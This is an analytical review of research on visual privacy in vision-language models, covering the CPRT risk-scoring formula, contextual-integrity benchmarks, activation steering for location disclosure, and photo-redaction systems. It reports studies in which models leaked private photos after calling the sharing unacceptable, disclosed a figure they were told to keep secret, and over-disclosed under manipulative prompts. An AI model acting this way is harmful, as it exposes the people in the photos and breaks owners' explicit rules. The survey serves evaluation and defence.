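| 4 | Is it generally harmless, but private in some situations? | Property, documents, metadata such as dates, people in the background | 1 | 0 to 0.292 |

The researchers also tie the levels to law, especially the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, but the match is loose. The GDPR puts health data in the same specially protected category as biometric data used for identification, yet CPRT ranks them a level apart. CPRT also places government ID numbers above health data, although the paper maps ID numbers to ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

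The raw score is a weighted sum:

raw = 330c₁ + 30c₂ + 5c₃ + c₄

where c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of attributes present at each level. An attribute counts once however many objects show it, so a crowd adds no more than a single passer-by.

The researchers set the weights by arithmetic, not by measuring danger, so that one attribute at any level would outweigh all the attributes at lower levels combined. The four level-4 attributes have a weight of 1 each, so a level-3 attribute needs at least 5. The five level-3 attributes bring the total to 5 × 5 + 4 = 29, so a level-2 attribute needs 30. The ten level-2 attributes bring it to 10 × 30 + 29 = 329, so a level-1 attribute needs 330. These are the smallest whole numbers that work, and adding an attribute to one of the lower levels would change them.

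The next step converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the most severe level present in the photo, w its weight, and M the highest raw score possible without any attribute above that level. M is 1,319 for level 1, 329 for level 2, 29 for level 3 and 4 for level 4. The paper's normalisation simplifies to:

r = (raw − w) / (M − w)

S = bottom of band + (width of band) × √r

A photo with a single attribute has r = 0 and gets the lowest score in its band. The formula uses a square root because the researchers expect each extra attribute to add less severity than the one before.

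To set the bands, they trained a small model to place photos close together if they shared the same most severe level and further apart if they didn't. They then used low percentiles of each group to draw the boundaries. Because the levels guided this training, the boundary at 0.711 reflects how well the model separated the levels, not how much worse a face is than a prescription.

### Scoring the café photo

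The photo of the woman in the café shows a face (level 1), medicine (level 2) and the café's name, which is a location cue (level 3). Count the interior as level 4, like the home interiors among the paper's examples, and the raw score is:

330 + 30 + 5 + 1 = 366

With M = 1,319, r is 36/989, or 0.036, and its square root is 0.191. The final score is 0.711 + 0.289 × 0.191 = 0.766.

Without the face, the raw score is 36 and the photo drops to level 2. Now r is 6/299, its square root is 0.142, and the score is 0.514 + 0.197 × 0.142 = 0.542.

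So removing the face lowers the score a good deal, as it should. The effect of the medicine is much stranger:

| Also in the photo | Score without medicine | Score with medicine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, location cue and interior | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.03 |
| Location cue and interior only | 0.337 | 0.542 | 0.20 |

Adding medicine raises the score about six times as much in a photo with no person as in one with the woman's face. If the danger lies in connecting the medicine to the woman, the score should rise more when she is in the photo. It rises less because her face has already put the photo in the top band, where 30 more raw points make little difference. Participants in the café experiment, by contrast, became far less comfortable when medicine appeared with a face, though they rated comfort and CPRT is meant to measure potential harm.

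In real annotations, the woman's face would also count more than once, because observers can usually tell her age and gender from it, and perhaps her ethnicity. If annotators ticked all three, the raw score would rise to 406 and the final score to 0.791.

### Weak cues never overtake a strong one

A photo with three level-3 cues and two level-4 cues has a raw score of 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, while a photo with a single level-2 cue has 30. Even all nine of the lower attributes together reach only 29. After normalisation they score 0.514, the same as a photo that shows only somebody's first name.

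This is awkward because the researchers say they built the taxonomy to address weak cues that together single someone out. A photo that reveals a young person's age and the Chicago postcode where fewer than 12 residents were under 65 has two level-3 cues and scores 0.393. A coffee cup with "Maria" on it scores higher, at 0.514, though a great many people are named Maria.

The best-known combination, postcode, birth date and gender, also scores low. The paper uses it to explain level 3, and three level-3 cues score 0.435. The questions for annotators put date of birth in level 2, which raises the score to 0.550. Both scores are well below the 0.711 for a face alone, even though by one estimate those three facts probably single out 87% of Americans.

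The paper opens with a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device, none of which identifies the patient on its own. If the wristband and the device both count as medical data and the room number counts as location, adding the device to the wristband doesn't change the score, because medical data is already counted, while adding the room number raises it from 0.514 to 0.539.

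In CPRT, the worst attribute therefore sets the band, and a weighted sum moves the score within it. The formula has no terms for particular combinations. Combinations matter mostly when attributes are sorted into levels, since this depends on whether an attribute needs others to become harmful. Once an attribute has a level, the formula does not account for whether those others are present.

Ranking photos this way has some advantages. A tool that warns people before they post should not rate a photo of a passport below one of a living room full of clues, and a strict order guarantees that it won't. The order also fits the dominance effect, in which one sensitive object decided about half of people's joint ratings. And anyone can recompute the score by hand, which is hard to do with a neural network.

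However, the order depends on level-1 attributes being enough for an adversary to identify someone without additional information, as the researchers say they are. That is reasonable for an open passport, but a stranger who sees a face still needs a labelled photo to compare it with, or a search engine that has one.

The researchers concede that attributes at the same level may differ substantially in identifying power, and that some combinations may be more dangerous than others. They also describe CPRT as context-agnostic, a foundation others could use to judge particular situations. These admissions are fair, but the one about combinations is more serious than it sounds because the paper is about compositional risk.

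### What the models were asked to do

The researchers used CPRT to test eight vision-language models on 6,736 images from VISPR's test set. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash first labeled whether an observer could infer each of the 22 attributes from each image. An attribute counted only if both models' output was a clear yes. The formula then turned these labels into a target score for each image.

Each model scored the risk of every image from 0 to 1 under each of three prompts. The first asked only for the score. The second added general hints, such as to consider whether outside information increases the risk. The third included the full taxonomy and said that higher levels should get higher scores, but didn't include the formula or the bands.

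Level accuracy is the share of images that a model put in the correct band. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the images matches that of the targets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Level accuracy, score only | Level accuracy, hints | Level accuracy, taxonomy | Rank correlation, score only | Rank correlation, taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
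| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.403 | 0.302 | 0.703 | 0.802 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.632 | 0.809 | 0.844 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.387 | 0.695 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.416 | 0.724 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.314 | 0.383 | 0.751 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.293 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 0.274 | 0.311 | 0.371 | 0.566 | 0.526 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.295 | 0.339 | 0.354 |

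Level 1, the top band, makes up 42.5% of the images, so a program that put every photo there would be more accurate than any of the eight models working without the taxonomy. With the taxonomy, only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 beat that program. But the models weren't told where the bands began. Even without the taxonomy, Gemini ranked the photos by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.802. Its scores were lower than the formula's by 0.17 on average, and the taxonomy removed nearly all of that gap.

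The improvement from 0.403 to 0.703 is mostly evidence that Gemini can follow a rubric, because the target scores come from the same taxonomy that the prompt gave it. A different team could write a taxonomy that ranks medical data above faces, and a capable model would probably follow that one too. Much stronger models released since these tests may well follow the original taxonomy more closely, but that wouldn't make its rankings correct.

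Gemini 3 Flash also helped write the answers it was then tested on. The researchers reply that spotting attributes and judging overall severity are different tasks. That's true, but if Gemini misses a street sign, the sign is missing from both the target and Gemini's own judgement, so the mistake doesn't lower its score. GPT-5.2 is closely related to the other annotator. Llama 4 Maverick, which wasn't used for annotation, gained almost nothing in level accuracy from the taxonomy. That may be because it didn't help write the answers or because it is a weaker model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

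### Scores in the middle of the scale

Models did worst on images between the extremes. Without the taxonomy, Gemini 3 Flash gave most photos without an identifiable person a score near zero. Even with the taxonomy, many images from the middle levels got scores near one end of the scale, usually the low end. Photos that combined location cues with age or gender got higher scores than harmless scenes, but lower ones than the formula gave. Models often scored credit cards too high, rating them as very risky even with no name visible, and sometimes did the same for objects that only looked like credit cards.

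The researchers conclude that models systematically underestimate risks that come from combinations, but this is only relative to the formula. Nobody tested whether a stranger could identify the people in those photos, so a low score for an unidentifiable pedestrian on a recognisable street may be sensible.

The same doubt applies to a test that tried to remove the effect of faces on the scores. The researchers chose 100 images that all the models had rated with confidence, most of them at level 1. They left the images unedited and told Gemini 3 Flash to assume that every face was perfectly anonymised. Photos with government IDs kept their high scores, but the scores for photos of medical settings often fell almost to zero, even when Gemini's reasoning included the sensitive information. The medical scores stayed higher when the prompt included the taxonomy.

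The researchers count the near-zero scores as failures. But under their own definition of level 2, a medical condition becomes harmful once it is associated with an identifiable person, and they had just told the model that the faces identified nobody. For the café photo, the formula gives 0.542 without the face. The model had no way to tell whether the woman was now anonymous, which would make that score too high, or whether her sister would post the picture under her own name, which might make it too low.

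### A smaller model on the user's own device

A privacy tool that sends every photo to a company's servers creates its own privacy problem. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B, which is small enough to run locally, on images from VISPR's validation set, using the taxonomy as instructions. Its level accuracy rose to 0.633, about the same as GPT-5.2 with the taxonomy, and its average error fell from 0.291 to 0.140.

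The model's rank correlation rose only slightly, from 0.751 with the taxonomy prompt alone to 0.762 after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning mainly taught the model which scores to give, and much less about which photos are riskier. It did improve at ranking photos within the same level, ordering 74.5% of the selected pairs correctly, up from 64.9%. A version half the size did nearly as well overall, but a 2B version gave only extreme scores.

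### How far people checked the labels

Seventeen PhD students answered the same 22 questions for a sample of 65 images, with two or three people per image. They agreed with each other 87.4% of the time. Llama 4 matched them best, at 82.4%, although it wasn't one of the models used as annotators. GPT-5.1 agreed with them 81.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, which was one of the annotators, matched them worst, at 74.6%.

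Agreement was lowest on level 3, where combinations matter most. The students agreed with each other 80% of the time, while models agreed with people or with other models only 57–59% of the time. Requiring both annotators to say yes removes some false labels, but it also removes anything that only one of them noticed. This is the less cautious choice for inference risk, because one observer is enough to work something out. The researchers acknowledge that privacy is a worst-case problem, but they wanted to measure what people infer on average and couldn't check whether a lone annotator's inference was correct.

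The students only said which attributes they could infer. They didn't rate how severe the privacy risk of any photo was, and nobody tried to identify the people in the photos, so there is still no independent evidence that a photo scoring 0.7 is more dangerous than one scoring 0.5.

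## Can a model tell who may see a photo, and for what purpose?

Suppose a man photographs the surgical wound on his stomach, with his hospital wristband in view. The photo could go to his surgeon or to his employer, which contextual integrity treats as two different flows of information:

| Parameter | To the doctor | To the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The same man, as an employee |
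| Sender | The patient | A receptionist at the clinic |
| Recipient | His surgeon | His manager |
| Information type | A wound and the name on a wristband | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to check that the wound is healing | Without his knowledge, to help decide whether to keep him on |

Most people would accept sending a photo of a wound to a doctor but object to sending it to an employer. A program that scores only the photo gives the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. On a test made entirely of such pairs, it would score exactly 50%, however good it was at recognising wounds.

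Knowing the recipient isn't enough either. If the man sends the photo to his manager himself, to explain why he can't lift boxes for a month, few people would object. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that leaving out any of the five parameters makes the analysis inconclusive. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) similarly argues that the text of a conversation alone doesn't contain enough information for a person or a computer to judge what may be passed on.

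### Asking people in advance

In *Cardea*, Shu, Zheng and Hui (2016) built a phone camera app that blurs bystanders' faces according to each bystander's wishes. A bystander who wanted protection had to register, let the app extract about 20 sets of measurements of her face, and upload them to a server. In a profile, she then listed the places where she wanted protection, such as a university campus, and chose the kinds of scene from groups such as medical care, religion, and eating and drinking. She could also upload the face measurements of anyone she didn't want to be seen with.

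When somebody else took a photo with the app, the phone sent the server the measurements of any faces it found. If the server recognised a registered person, it looked up her profile. Hand gestures took priority over everything else in the profile. She could make a victory sign to agree to appear or raise her palm to refuse. If she made no gesture, the app checked whether the phone was in one of her chosen locations, then checked the scene and her companions, and blurred her face if the profile called for it.

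In a test with five registered volunteers and 224 photos, Cardea handled 86.4% of faces correctly. It blurred 80.4% of the faces that needed protection and left alone 91.0% of those that didn't. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Shu and colleagues kept only photos in which the app had detected the faces. The app also missed 23% of raised palms, though a missed palm made no difference if the person's profile already covered the scene.

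Users had to give up a good deal of privacy to get this protection. The server held their faces, the places they considered sensitive and the faces of people they did not want to be seen with, who may never have agreed to the upload. Shu and colleagues assume that the server can be trusted, and they acknowledge that a photographer without the app can ignore everyone's wishes.

Cardea's profiles also cover only the moment when someone takes the photo, with no entry for who will receive it or why. The woman in the café could ask for protection wherever people eat and drink, but the app would then blur her face in a photo meant for her sister. If she made a victory sign to prevent this, her face would also be visible if the café used the photo in an advertisement.

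### The same photo with two recipients

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, January 2026) tests whether models take the recipient and purpose into account. For each of a set of VISPR photos, GPT-4o wrote two scenarios, one where sharing the photo is appropriate and one where it isn't. In the example GPT-4o was given, a photographer has a picture of a festival participant in traditional dress. Sending it to a cultural archivist is appropriate, but sending it to an employer who is screening her without her knowledge is not. The final benchmark has 1,026 such pairs from ten areas of life, including healthcare, finance and education.

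Each case comes in three versions, which Wang and Zhang call tiers:

- **Seed:** a single question that names the sender, subject, recipient and transmission principle.
- **Story:** six sentences of background, including a practical reason for sharing the photo.
- **Trace:** a log from a simulated office assistant that has been searching files and messages and has just retrieved the photo.

The 11 models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Mistral Large 3 and eight open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. When asked whether sharing was acceptable, the models were right 83–98% of the time on seeds, 80–95% on stories and 80–90% on traces. But the question includes the transmission principle, which in the festival example is "Evaluative reuse without subject awareness or consent". A model can answer "no" based on that phrase, without using the photo or any knowledge of festivals.

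The models did much worse when they had to take the assistant's next step themselves. They could leak a photo by attaching the file, describing its private content in the message, or both. GPT-4o leaked the photo in 90.4% of the inappropriate cases, almost as often as it shared it in the appropriate ones (98.3%). GPT-5 did best but still leaked it in 56.9% of the inappropriate cases, compared with 79–92% for the other nine models.

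A correct judgement can have little effect on what a model does. Qwen3-VL 30B's scores imply that it answered "no" in about 85% of the inappropriate trace cases, yet it leaked the photo in 91.6% of them. So in at least three quarters of these cases, it took an action it had called unacceptable when asked.

The models leaked private text much less often than private images. The rate for text was a little over 40% for GPT-4o and 20.2% for GPT-5. Wang and Zhang conclude that models protect text better than images, but the design of the test may explain part of the gap. They wrote each story so that the photo was important to the task, and the log stopped just after the assistant retrieved it. The private text was only one of several things the assistant had found. Leaving a sentence out of an email is also easier than removing part of an attached photo. A fairer test would put the same fact,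 such as a diagnosis, in a photo in half the cases and in a note in the other half.

Wang and Zhang then tried four additions to the prompt on two of the models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model shared the photo.

| Added instruction | Mistral Large 3, inappropriate | Mistral Large 3, appropriate | Qwen3-VL 8B, inappropriate | Qwen3-VL 8B, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
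| None | 82.1 | 97.3 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| Review the photo with a checklist | 62.9 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 90.2 |
| Refuse if there is any violation | 63.5 | 93.3 | 54.8 | 86.4 |
| Think step by step first | 8.6 | 13.4 | 69.1 | 91.0 |
| Check contextual integrity | 29.6 | 92.0 | 13.1 | 90.4 |

Thinking step by step made Mistral withhold nearly everything and changed Qwen's behaviour only a little. The contextual integrity check was the only instruction that greatly reduced leaks from both models without stopping appropriate sharing. Under this instruction, the model must check whether this sender may share this photo of this subject with this recipient under this principle, and refuse if not. This is essentially the yes-or-no question that the models already answered well. But the benchmark supplied these parameters, and an assistant on someone's phone would have to find them first.

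### Deciding how precisely to locate a photo

When someone asks a VLM where a photo was taken, the model usually has no information about who is asking. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) sets out norms for this situation and applies them to 1,200 real photos. Each photo has one of three labels: withhold the location, name only the country or city, or give the exact place.

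Annotators chose the label after answering six questions about the photo. These covered how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer meant to capture the place or an activity, whether faces were visible, whether the people were with the photographer, and whether the photographer had probably overlooked a clue such as a tiny street sign. Under the guidelines, a model can usually give the exact location of a landmark that is the focus of the photo. By default it should withhold the location of homes, religious gatherings, politically sensitive events, unlawful acts and children. Yang and colleagues based these exceptions partly on the GDPR, an international human rights treaty and a US law on children's privacy.

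The benchmark treats the recipient as anyone who might ask, including someone malicious. The right label then depends only on the photo, so a program could in principle work it out from the pixels. The drawback is that a woman who has forgotten where she took a holiday photo gets the same answer as a man who is stalking her.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models. When asked simply for a photo's location, even the best model, OpenAI's o3, gave the right level of detail for only 49.7% of the photos. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% and too little for 7.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave too much for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%.

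### Steering a model's answer from inside

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tried to correct this in four small open models. As a VLM processes a photo and a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A simple formula predicted the right label for 54–59% of photos from the activations just before the answer began, while the models' answers matched that label for only 28–47%. So the models often failed to use information in their activations about the right level of detail.

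Their method uses this information in two steps. It first finds a direction a in the activations that runs from photos labelled "exact place" towards photos labelled "withhold". A new photo's position along this direction is

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h is its activations and h̄ is the average over the training photos. Two cut-off points on this scale divide the photos into the three levels.

The second step changes the answer as the model writes it. Chen and colleagues collected the model's ordinary answers and averaged the activations of those that withheld the location, those that named a country or city, and those that gave an exact place. Subtracting the country-or-city average from each of the other two gives two vectors, one for less detail and one for more. The method adds the appropriate vector v, multiplied by a strength α, at one layer:

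new h = h + αv

If the chosen level is country or city, it adds nothing. The model's own weights never change.

| Model | Over-disclosure, before → after | Under-disclosure, before → after | Right level, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% | 39.9% → 54.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% | 47.3% → 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% | 38.7% → 54.3% |
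| InstructBLIP 7B | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% | 33.0% → 54.1% |

Steering reduced over-disclosure in all four models and under-disclosure in three, so it didn't just make them more cautious. But the results are still poor. A program that always withheld the location would be right for 40% of the test photos, because withholding is the correct answer for 98 of the 243. Even after steering, the models revealed at least the country for 33–54% of the photos whose location they should have withheld.

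Some of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong level, and others from failing to follow the chosen level. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level for every photo without changing the steering, the models gave the right amount of detail 65–74% of the time.

Steering only slightly weakened other abilities. On three general tests that involve answering questions about images, it lowered scores by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of 12 comparisons and by 4.3 points in the other. Each test had only about 200 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

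Ordinary fine-tuning matched the labels better on Qwen3.5 (64.2%) and Llama (60.5%), but it cut InstructBLIP's score on one general test from 75.6% to 43.9%. On Qwen3.5, stating the method's chosen level in the prompt worked better still (65.4%). Qwen3.5 is the newest of the four models, and models that follow written instructions well may not need steering.

Steering also did little against people determined to get an answer. When prompts were written to manipulate the model, three of the four models over-disclosed more with steering than without it, and Llama's rate rose from 38% to 53%. Chen and colleagues then included such prompts when fitting the part that chooses the level, which helped both Qwen models but made no difference to Llama. This weakness is serious because a stalker is more likely than most people to keep trying different prompts.

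### Following a written rule

A document's owner can state a rule instead of relying on a model's grasp of social norms. *Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, January 2026) tests whether models follow such rules when they answer questions about business reports and similar documents. Each rule consists of "Do not disclose" followed by a particular item, such as a company's revenue in the Middle East. The benchmark has 443 questions that ask for the forbidden item directly and 698 that ask for a summary which would naturally include it.

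GPT-5.2 leaked the item in 8.1% of answers to direct questions and 25.7% of answers to indirect ones. The rates were 31.4% and 46.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 75.6% and 93.5% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 235B. In one example, GPT-5.2 multiplied a percentage from a pie chart by the total revenue given in the text to get the figure it had been told to keep secret.

Jang and colleagues propose having the model split its draft answer into separate facts, check each one against the rule, and write the final answer from those that pass. With Gemini 3 Flash, this reduced leaks on indirect questions from 64.6% to 30.5%, but the share of required points the answers covered also fell, from 69.0% to 55.8%. Asking the model to revise its draft left more leaks (38.8%) but covered 66.9% of the required points, so the better method depends on how much harm a leak would do.

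Checking facts one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. Jang and colleagues present one answer as a success because it leaves out a president's 37% approval rating, as the rule required. The same answer includes his 59% disapproval rating, so a reader can work out that his approval was at most 41%.

### Whose norms?

A model can score well on these benchmarks only by agreeing with whoever wrote the answers. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers for MPCI-Bench, and five computer science graduate students checked a sample of 50 stories. Yang and colleagues wrote the guidelines for the location benchmark. After training, two annotators agreed closely on the right level of detail for 200 photos (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83). Their agreement is evidence that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the public would have written the same ones.

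Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticised earlier language-model benchmarks for treating legal compliance as if it were privacy. They point out that taking a photo of a stranger on a train may be legal but could still violate the stranger's privacy. Norms also differ between communities in ways that laws may not reflect.

Telling a model which country is involved may not solve this. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of how people in 90 societies judge 150 everyday situations. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at predicting which societies would find a given behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations of only 0.23 to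 0.33. Prompts in local languages helped a little. The survey covered behaviour such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper in various places, so it is only indirect evidence about privacy.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models apply privacy norms more strictly than people do in casual situations, whereas the models in MPCI-Bench overshared. The difference may be because those models had a task to finish.

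Wang and Zhang concede that their benchmark doesn't fully capture how expectations vary between cultures. Yang and colleagues concede the same, but they defend using a shared norm based on what people on average would expect. They argue that a VLM normally has only the photo and can't ask the person who posted it. Even if it could, that person may not have noticed the street sign in the background or thought about what the other people in the photo would want.

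This is a good defence of having some default, since a model that answers strangers' questions has to choose how much detail to give. It is a weaker defence of this particular default, because an average depends on whom it covers, and two trained annotators can't represent the world. The objection matters more for some results than others. A Turkish or Brazilian panel might well move some photos from "city" to "exact place", which would change every accuracy figure in the steering experiment. But a different panel wouldn't explain why Qwen3-VL 30B called an action unacceptable and then took it, or why GPT-5.2 disclosed a figure after an explicit instruction not to.

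### What a system has to be told

Cardea and Doc-PP avoid much of the dispute about norms by letting people state their own wishes, but somebody then has to supply them. A system that judges whether a photo may be shared would need at least the following information, none of which it can reliably get from the image:

- who is sending the photo, and how they got it
- who will receive it, and in what role
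- what the recipient will use it for, and whether they may pass it on
- whether the people in it agreed to this use
- whose wishes or which community's norms apply

A phone can supply some of this information. It can identify the account sending the photo, and its address book may contain the recipient's name. But the name doesn't establish the recipient's role, because a friend may also be a manager.

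The information may also be false. Yang and colleagues warn that a person asking about someone else's photo can't be relied on to describe the context honestly. If an assistant releases the photo of the wound to anyone who claims to be a surgeon, the man's manager could see it by making the same claim.

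## How do systems choose what to hide in a photo?

Redaction software has to turn a judgement about a whole photo into a decision about which pixels to hide. For the photo of the woman in the café, a high risk score doesn't show whether to hide her face, the medicine packet, the café's name or all three. Hiding her face may be enough, because a stranger could then learn little about her from the packet. Hiding the packet instead may also be enough, because the photo would then just show a woman having coffee. But if she wants her sister to check the tablets, the packet has to stay visible.

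### Hiding everything on a list

The simplest programs hide every object in a chosen category. *From See to Shield* (Akcay, Rao and colleagues, 2025) credits Orekondy, Fritz and Schiele (2018) with automating this first. They started from the VISPR dataset and kept photos whose private details have a definite place in the image, since a program can black out a signature but not a hobby. Their dataset, VISPR-Redactions, has 8,473 images with outlines around 24 kinds of private detail, including faces, medical items and landmarks. They then tested segmentation programs, which assign each pixel to a category, and masked the private pixels.

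Such a program hides whatever it recognises from the list, so the sister would get a picture with the packet blacked out.

Users can also write the list themselves. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VisShield, which takes an instruction defining the private information to hide, such as names and email addresses, with an example of each. A vision-language model returns a box around each matching piece of text, and the program fills the box with the colour of its top-left corner. F1 was between 0.90 and 1.00 for all eight kinds of text tested. However, the researchers made the test images by printing fake details over photos in ordinary fonts, and these are probably much easier to read than a crumpled prescription. VisShield also judges each piece of text separately, so it treats a name the same way whether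 or not a diagnosis appears next to it.

Google added a Redact tool to its Photos app in September 2026. Moon (2026), in *Google Photos' new Redact tool*, calls it AI-powered, but the user seems to choose what to hide. Gangwar (2026), in *These Google Photos features are now available to even more users*, describes it as a pen among the app's markup tools, and the Tom's Guide headline *Google Photos now lets you pixelate sensitive info with a single swipe* also suggests that people mark the area by hand. A tool like this needs no definition of privacy, and it works for combinations of details if the user thinks of them, but it doesn't help someone who overlooks a sensitive detail, such as a street sign.

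### Correcting a label from nearby text

From See to Shield describes a system for organisations that share a collection of images among people with different roles. Akcay and colleagues use three kinds of detector. A segmentation program outlines faces, signatures and other objects with irregular shapes. Another program reads the text, and a language model called BERT classifies it to find names, dates and phone numbers. An ordinary object detector finds bank cards, passports and tickets.

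The system then uses context to correct the labels. If it reads "dob" or "born" and the nearest item is labelled "date", it changes that label to "birth date". If it reads "surname" and the nearest item is labelled "safe", it relabels the item as a name, and it relabels a safe item as a place if it reads a word such as "city". A further step, Context-Aware Post Correction, reads the text inside a detected document and relabels the document if necessary. This helps distinguish a driver's licence from a student card, which look similar to an object detector.

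The researchers report relative gains of 5% in F1 for text, from 79.8 to 84.2, and 10% in mean average precision for documents, from 58.8 to 64.5. Mean average precision measures how well a detector both names and locates objects, averaged over the categories.

The whole gain in F1 comes from birth dates, where it rose from 11.2 to 45.1. The other six categories got slightly worse on average, mainly because phone numbers fell from 89.6 to 84.7. The gain for documents is broader. Driver's licences rose from 51.6 to 74.5, student cards from 52.4 to 67.1 and tickets from 70.3 to 77.9, while receipts fell from 51.1 to 46.6.

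Correction can't help with an object that the detector missed. The segmentation program that Akcay and colleagues chose overlapped the true area of faces by 74%, but that of medical items by only 11%. None of the six programs they compared did better than about 18% on medical items. They attribute this to a shortage of training examples, since people seldom publish such photos. Yet medicine was the object that troubled people most in the same group's café experiment. In the café photo, the system would be far more likely to hide the woman's face than the packet.

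After correction, each object gets a fixed sensitivity score for its category, based on average ratings from VISPR participants. An administrator divides the scores into groups, four in the experiments, and the system encrypts each region with its group's key. It then locks each key with attribute-based encryption, which lets people open something only if their attributes, such as being a doctor, satisfy a written policy. With three groups and three attributes, the policies could be:

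- P₁ = a₁ or a₂ or a₃
- P₂ = a₂ or a₃
- P₃ = a₃

For example, a receptionist, a nurse and a doctor could all see the least sensitive regions of an image, but only the doctor could see the most sensitive ones. On a laptop, detection took about 6 seconds per image, encryption 11.5 seconds and decryption less than a second. Encryption made the files 38% larger.

Unlike a list of categories, these policies take account of who is looking at the photo. But the system doesn't model combinations of objects. It uses nearby text to identify an object, whose score then stays the same whatever else is in the photo.

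The nested groups also rule out some reasonable policies. Anyone who can open one group can open every group below it, so a pharmacist who needs to see the medicine can also see any less sensitive regions, such as the patient's face. And no arrangement of the groups can let someone see either of two objects but not both, which a policy about combinations would often require.

### Finding identifying details in street scenes

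A delivery van with a company's name on it can identify its driver, while a plain white van usually can't. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to find such details in street photos, like those car makers collect to train self-driving software.

The system begins with fixed rules. It finds every person and has a vision-language model (VLM) describe their pose, build and actions. It then picks new clothing colours at random and generates a different person in the same pose. It blurs number plates and leaves traffic signs alone because they are public.

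Three agents, which are language models with assigned roles and tools, then find and replace anything else that might identify someone. The auditor lists up to five items, such as a van with a logo, a poster with a phone number or a window with a view of somebody's belongings. The generative agent replaces each item with generated content, and the orchestrator tracks the work. The auditor then checks a copy of the photo in which the areas already processed are blacked out. If it finds more items, the agents repeat the process, for up to three rounds in total.

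A program that matches pictures of the same pedestrian ranked the right person first for 62.4% of the original pictures but only 16.9% of the altered ones. This drop comes from the fixed rules for replacing people, so it isn't evidence that the agents' reasoning about context works.

The evidence for the agents is weaker. In 1,525 street photos, they found 1,107 further items, mostly markings on vehicles (635) and signs or other text (418). The paper compares this with zero for the fixed rules alone, but those rules don't look for such items. Nobody checked how many of the 1,107 could identify anyone. The agents also doubled the processing time, from 68 to 134 seconds per photo on two powerful graphics cards.

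On VISPR-Redactions, where people outlined the private areas, the agents' method found 26% of the private area, while a detector trained on the dataset found 78%. The limit of five items may have contributed to the gap, since these photos have 5.6 private objects on average. Aufschläger and colleagues mainly blame the VLM's inability to locate objects precisely, and suggest leaving faces and bodies to trained detectors.

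Context here means the features and surroundings of one item, such as whether a sign is public or on private property. The auditor is told to skip common vehicles without distinguishing marks. That is reasonable for a single car, but an ordinary red car outside a recognisable house may let a neighbour work out whose photo it is. Repeating the check could catch an item the auditor overlooked, but the instructions don't cover what the remaining items reveal together.

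### Starting from the person's own concern

Before it looks for risks, Imago Obscura (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) asks users why they want to share the photo and whether anything about it worries them. Users can also click on the parts that concern them. Monteiro, Wu and Das designed it this way after watching seven experienced image editors, who often hid different things in the same photo because they had different audiences in mind.

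One program labels the objects in the photo, and GPT-4o receives these labels, the user's answers, a list of sensitive content and five categories of risk. The categories are revealing something personal, exposing an identity, leaking confidential information, giving away a location and exposing a bystander. For each risk it finds, the tool lists the objects that cause it, who might exploit it, and whether its severity is high, medium or low. The user can accept each risk or choose how to hide the objects, and another program finds the objects' exact outlines.

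In one example, a mother wants to share a photo of her child's birthday. The tool points out that the number on the candle reveals the child's age and offers to remove it. In another, a climber's face is already hidden, but her tattoo could still identify her, so the tool offers to replace the tattoo.

Fifteen people each tried Imago Obscura on four of their own photos, two they had already posted and two they had held back because of privacy concerns. They rated the risk in each photo on a five-point scale before and after editing it with the tool. The average rating fell by 2.26 points for the photos they had held back and by 0.13 for those they had posted, and the smaller drop was not statistically significant. The edits made no significant difference to how well people thought the photos expressed what they wanted to share.

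Participants also agreed strongly that the tool helped them recognise risks (4.53 out of 5). One hadn't considered that somebody might identify a building in her photo. Another had already posted a photo with a very private friend in the background, and said he would blur the friend if he posted it again.

These are measures of comfort and awareness. Nobody tested whether a stranger could learn less from the edited photos. There was no comparison group using an ordinary editor, and the participants, aged 18 to 31 and all from universities, knew the tool's purpose before they rated anything. The photos people had held back also had the most room to improve. Some participants said they would now share fewer photos. Others said they felt confident that all the risks had been dealt with, which could make them careless about risks the tool had missed.

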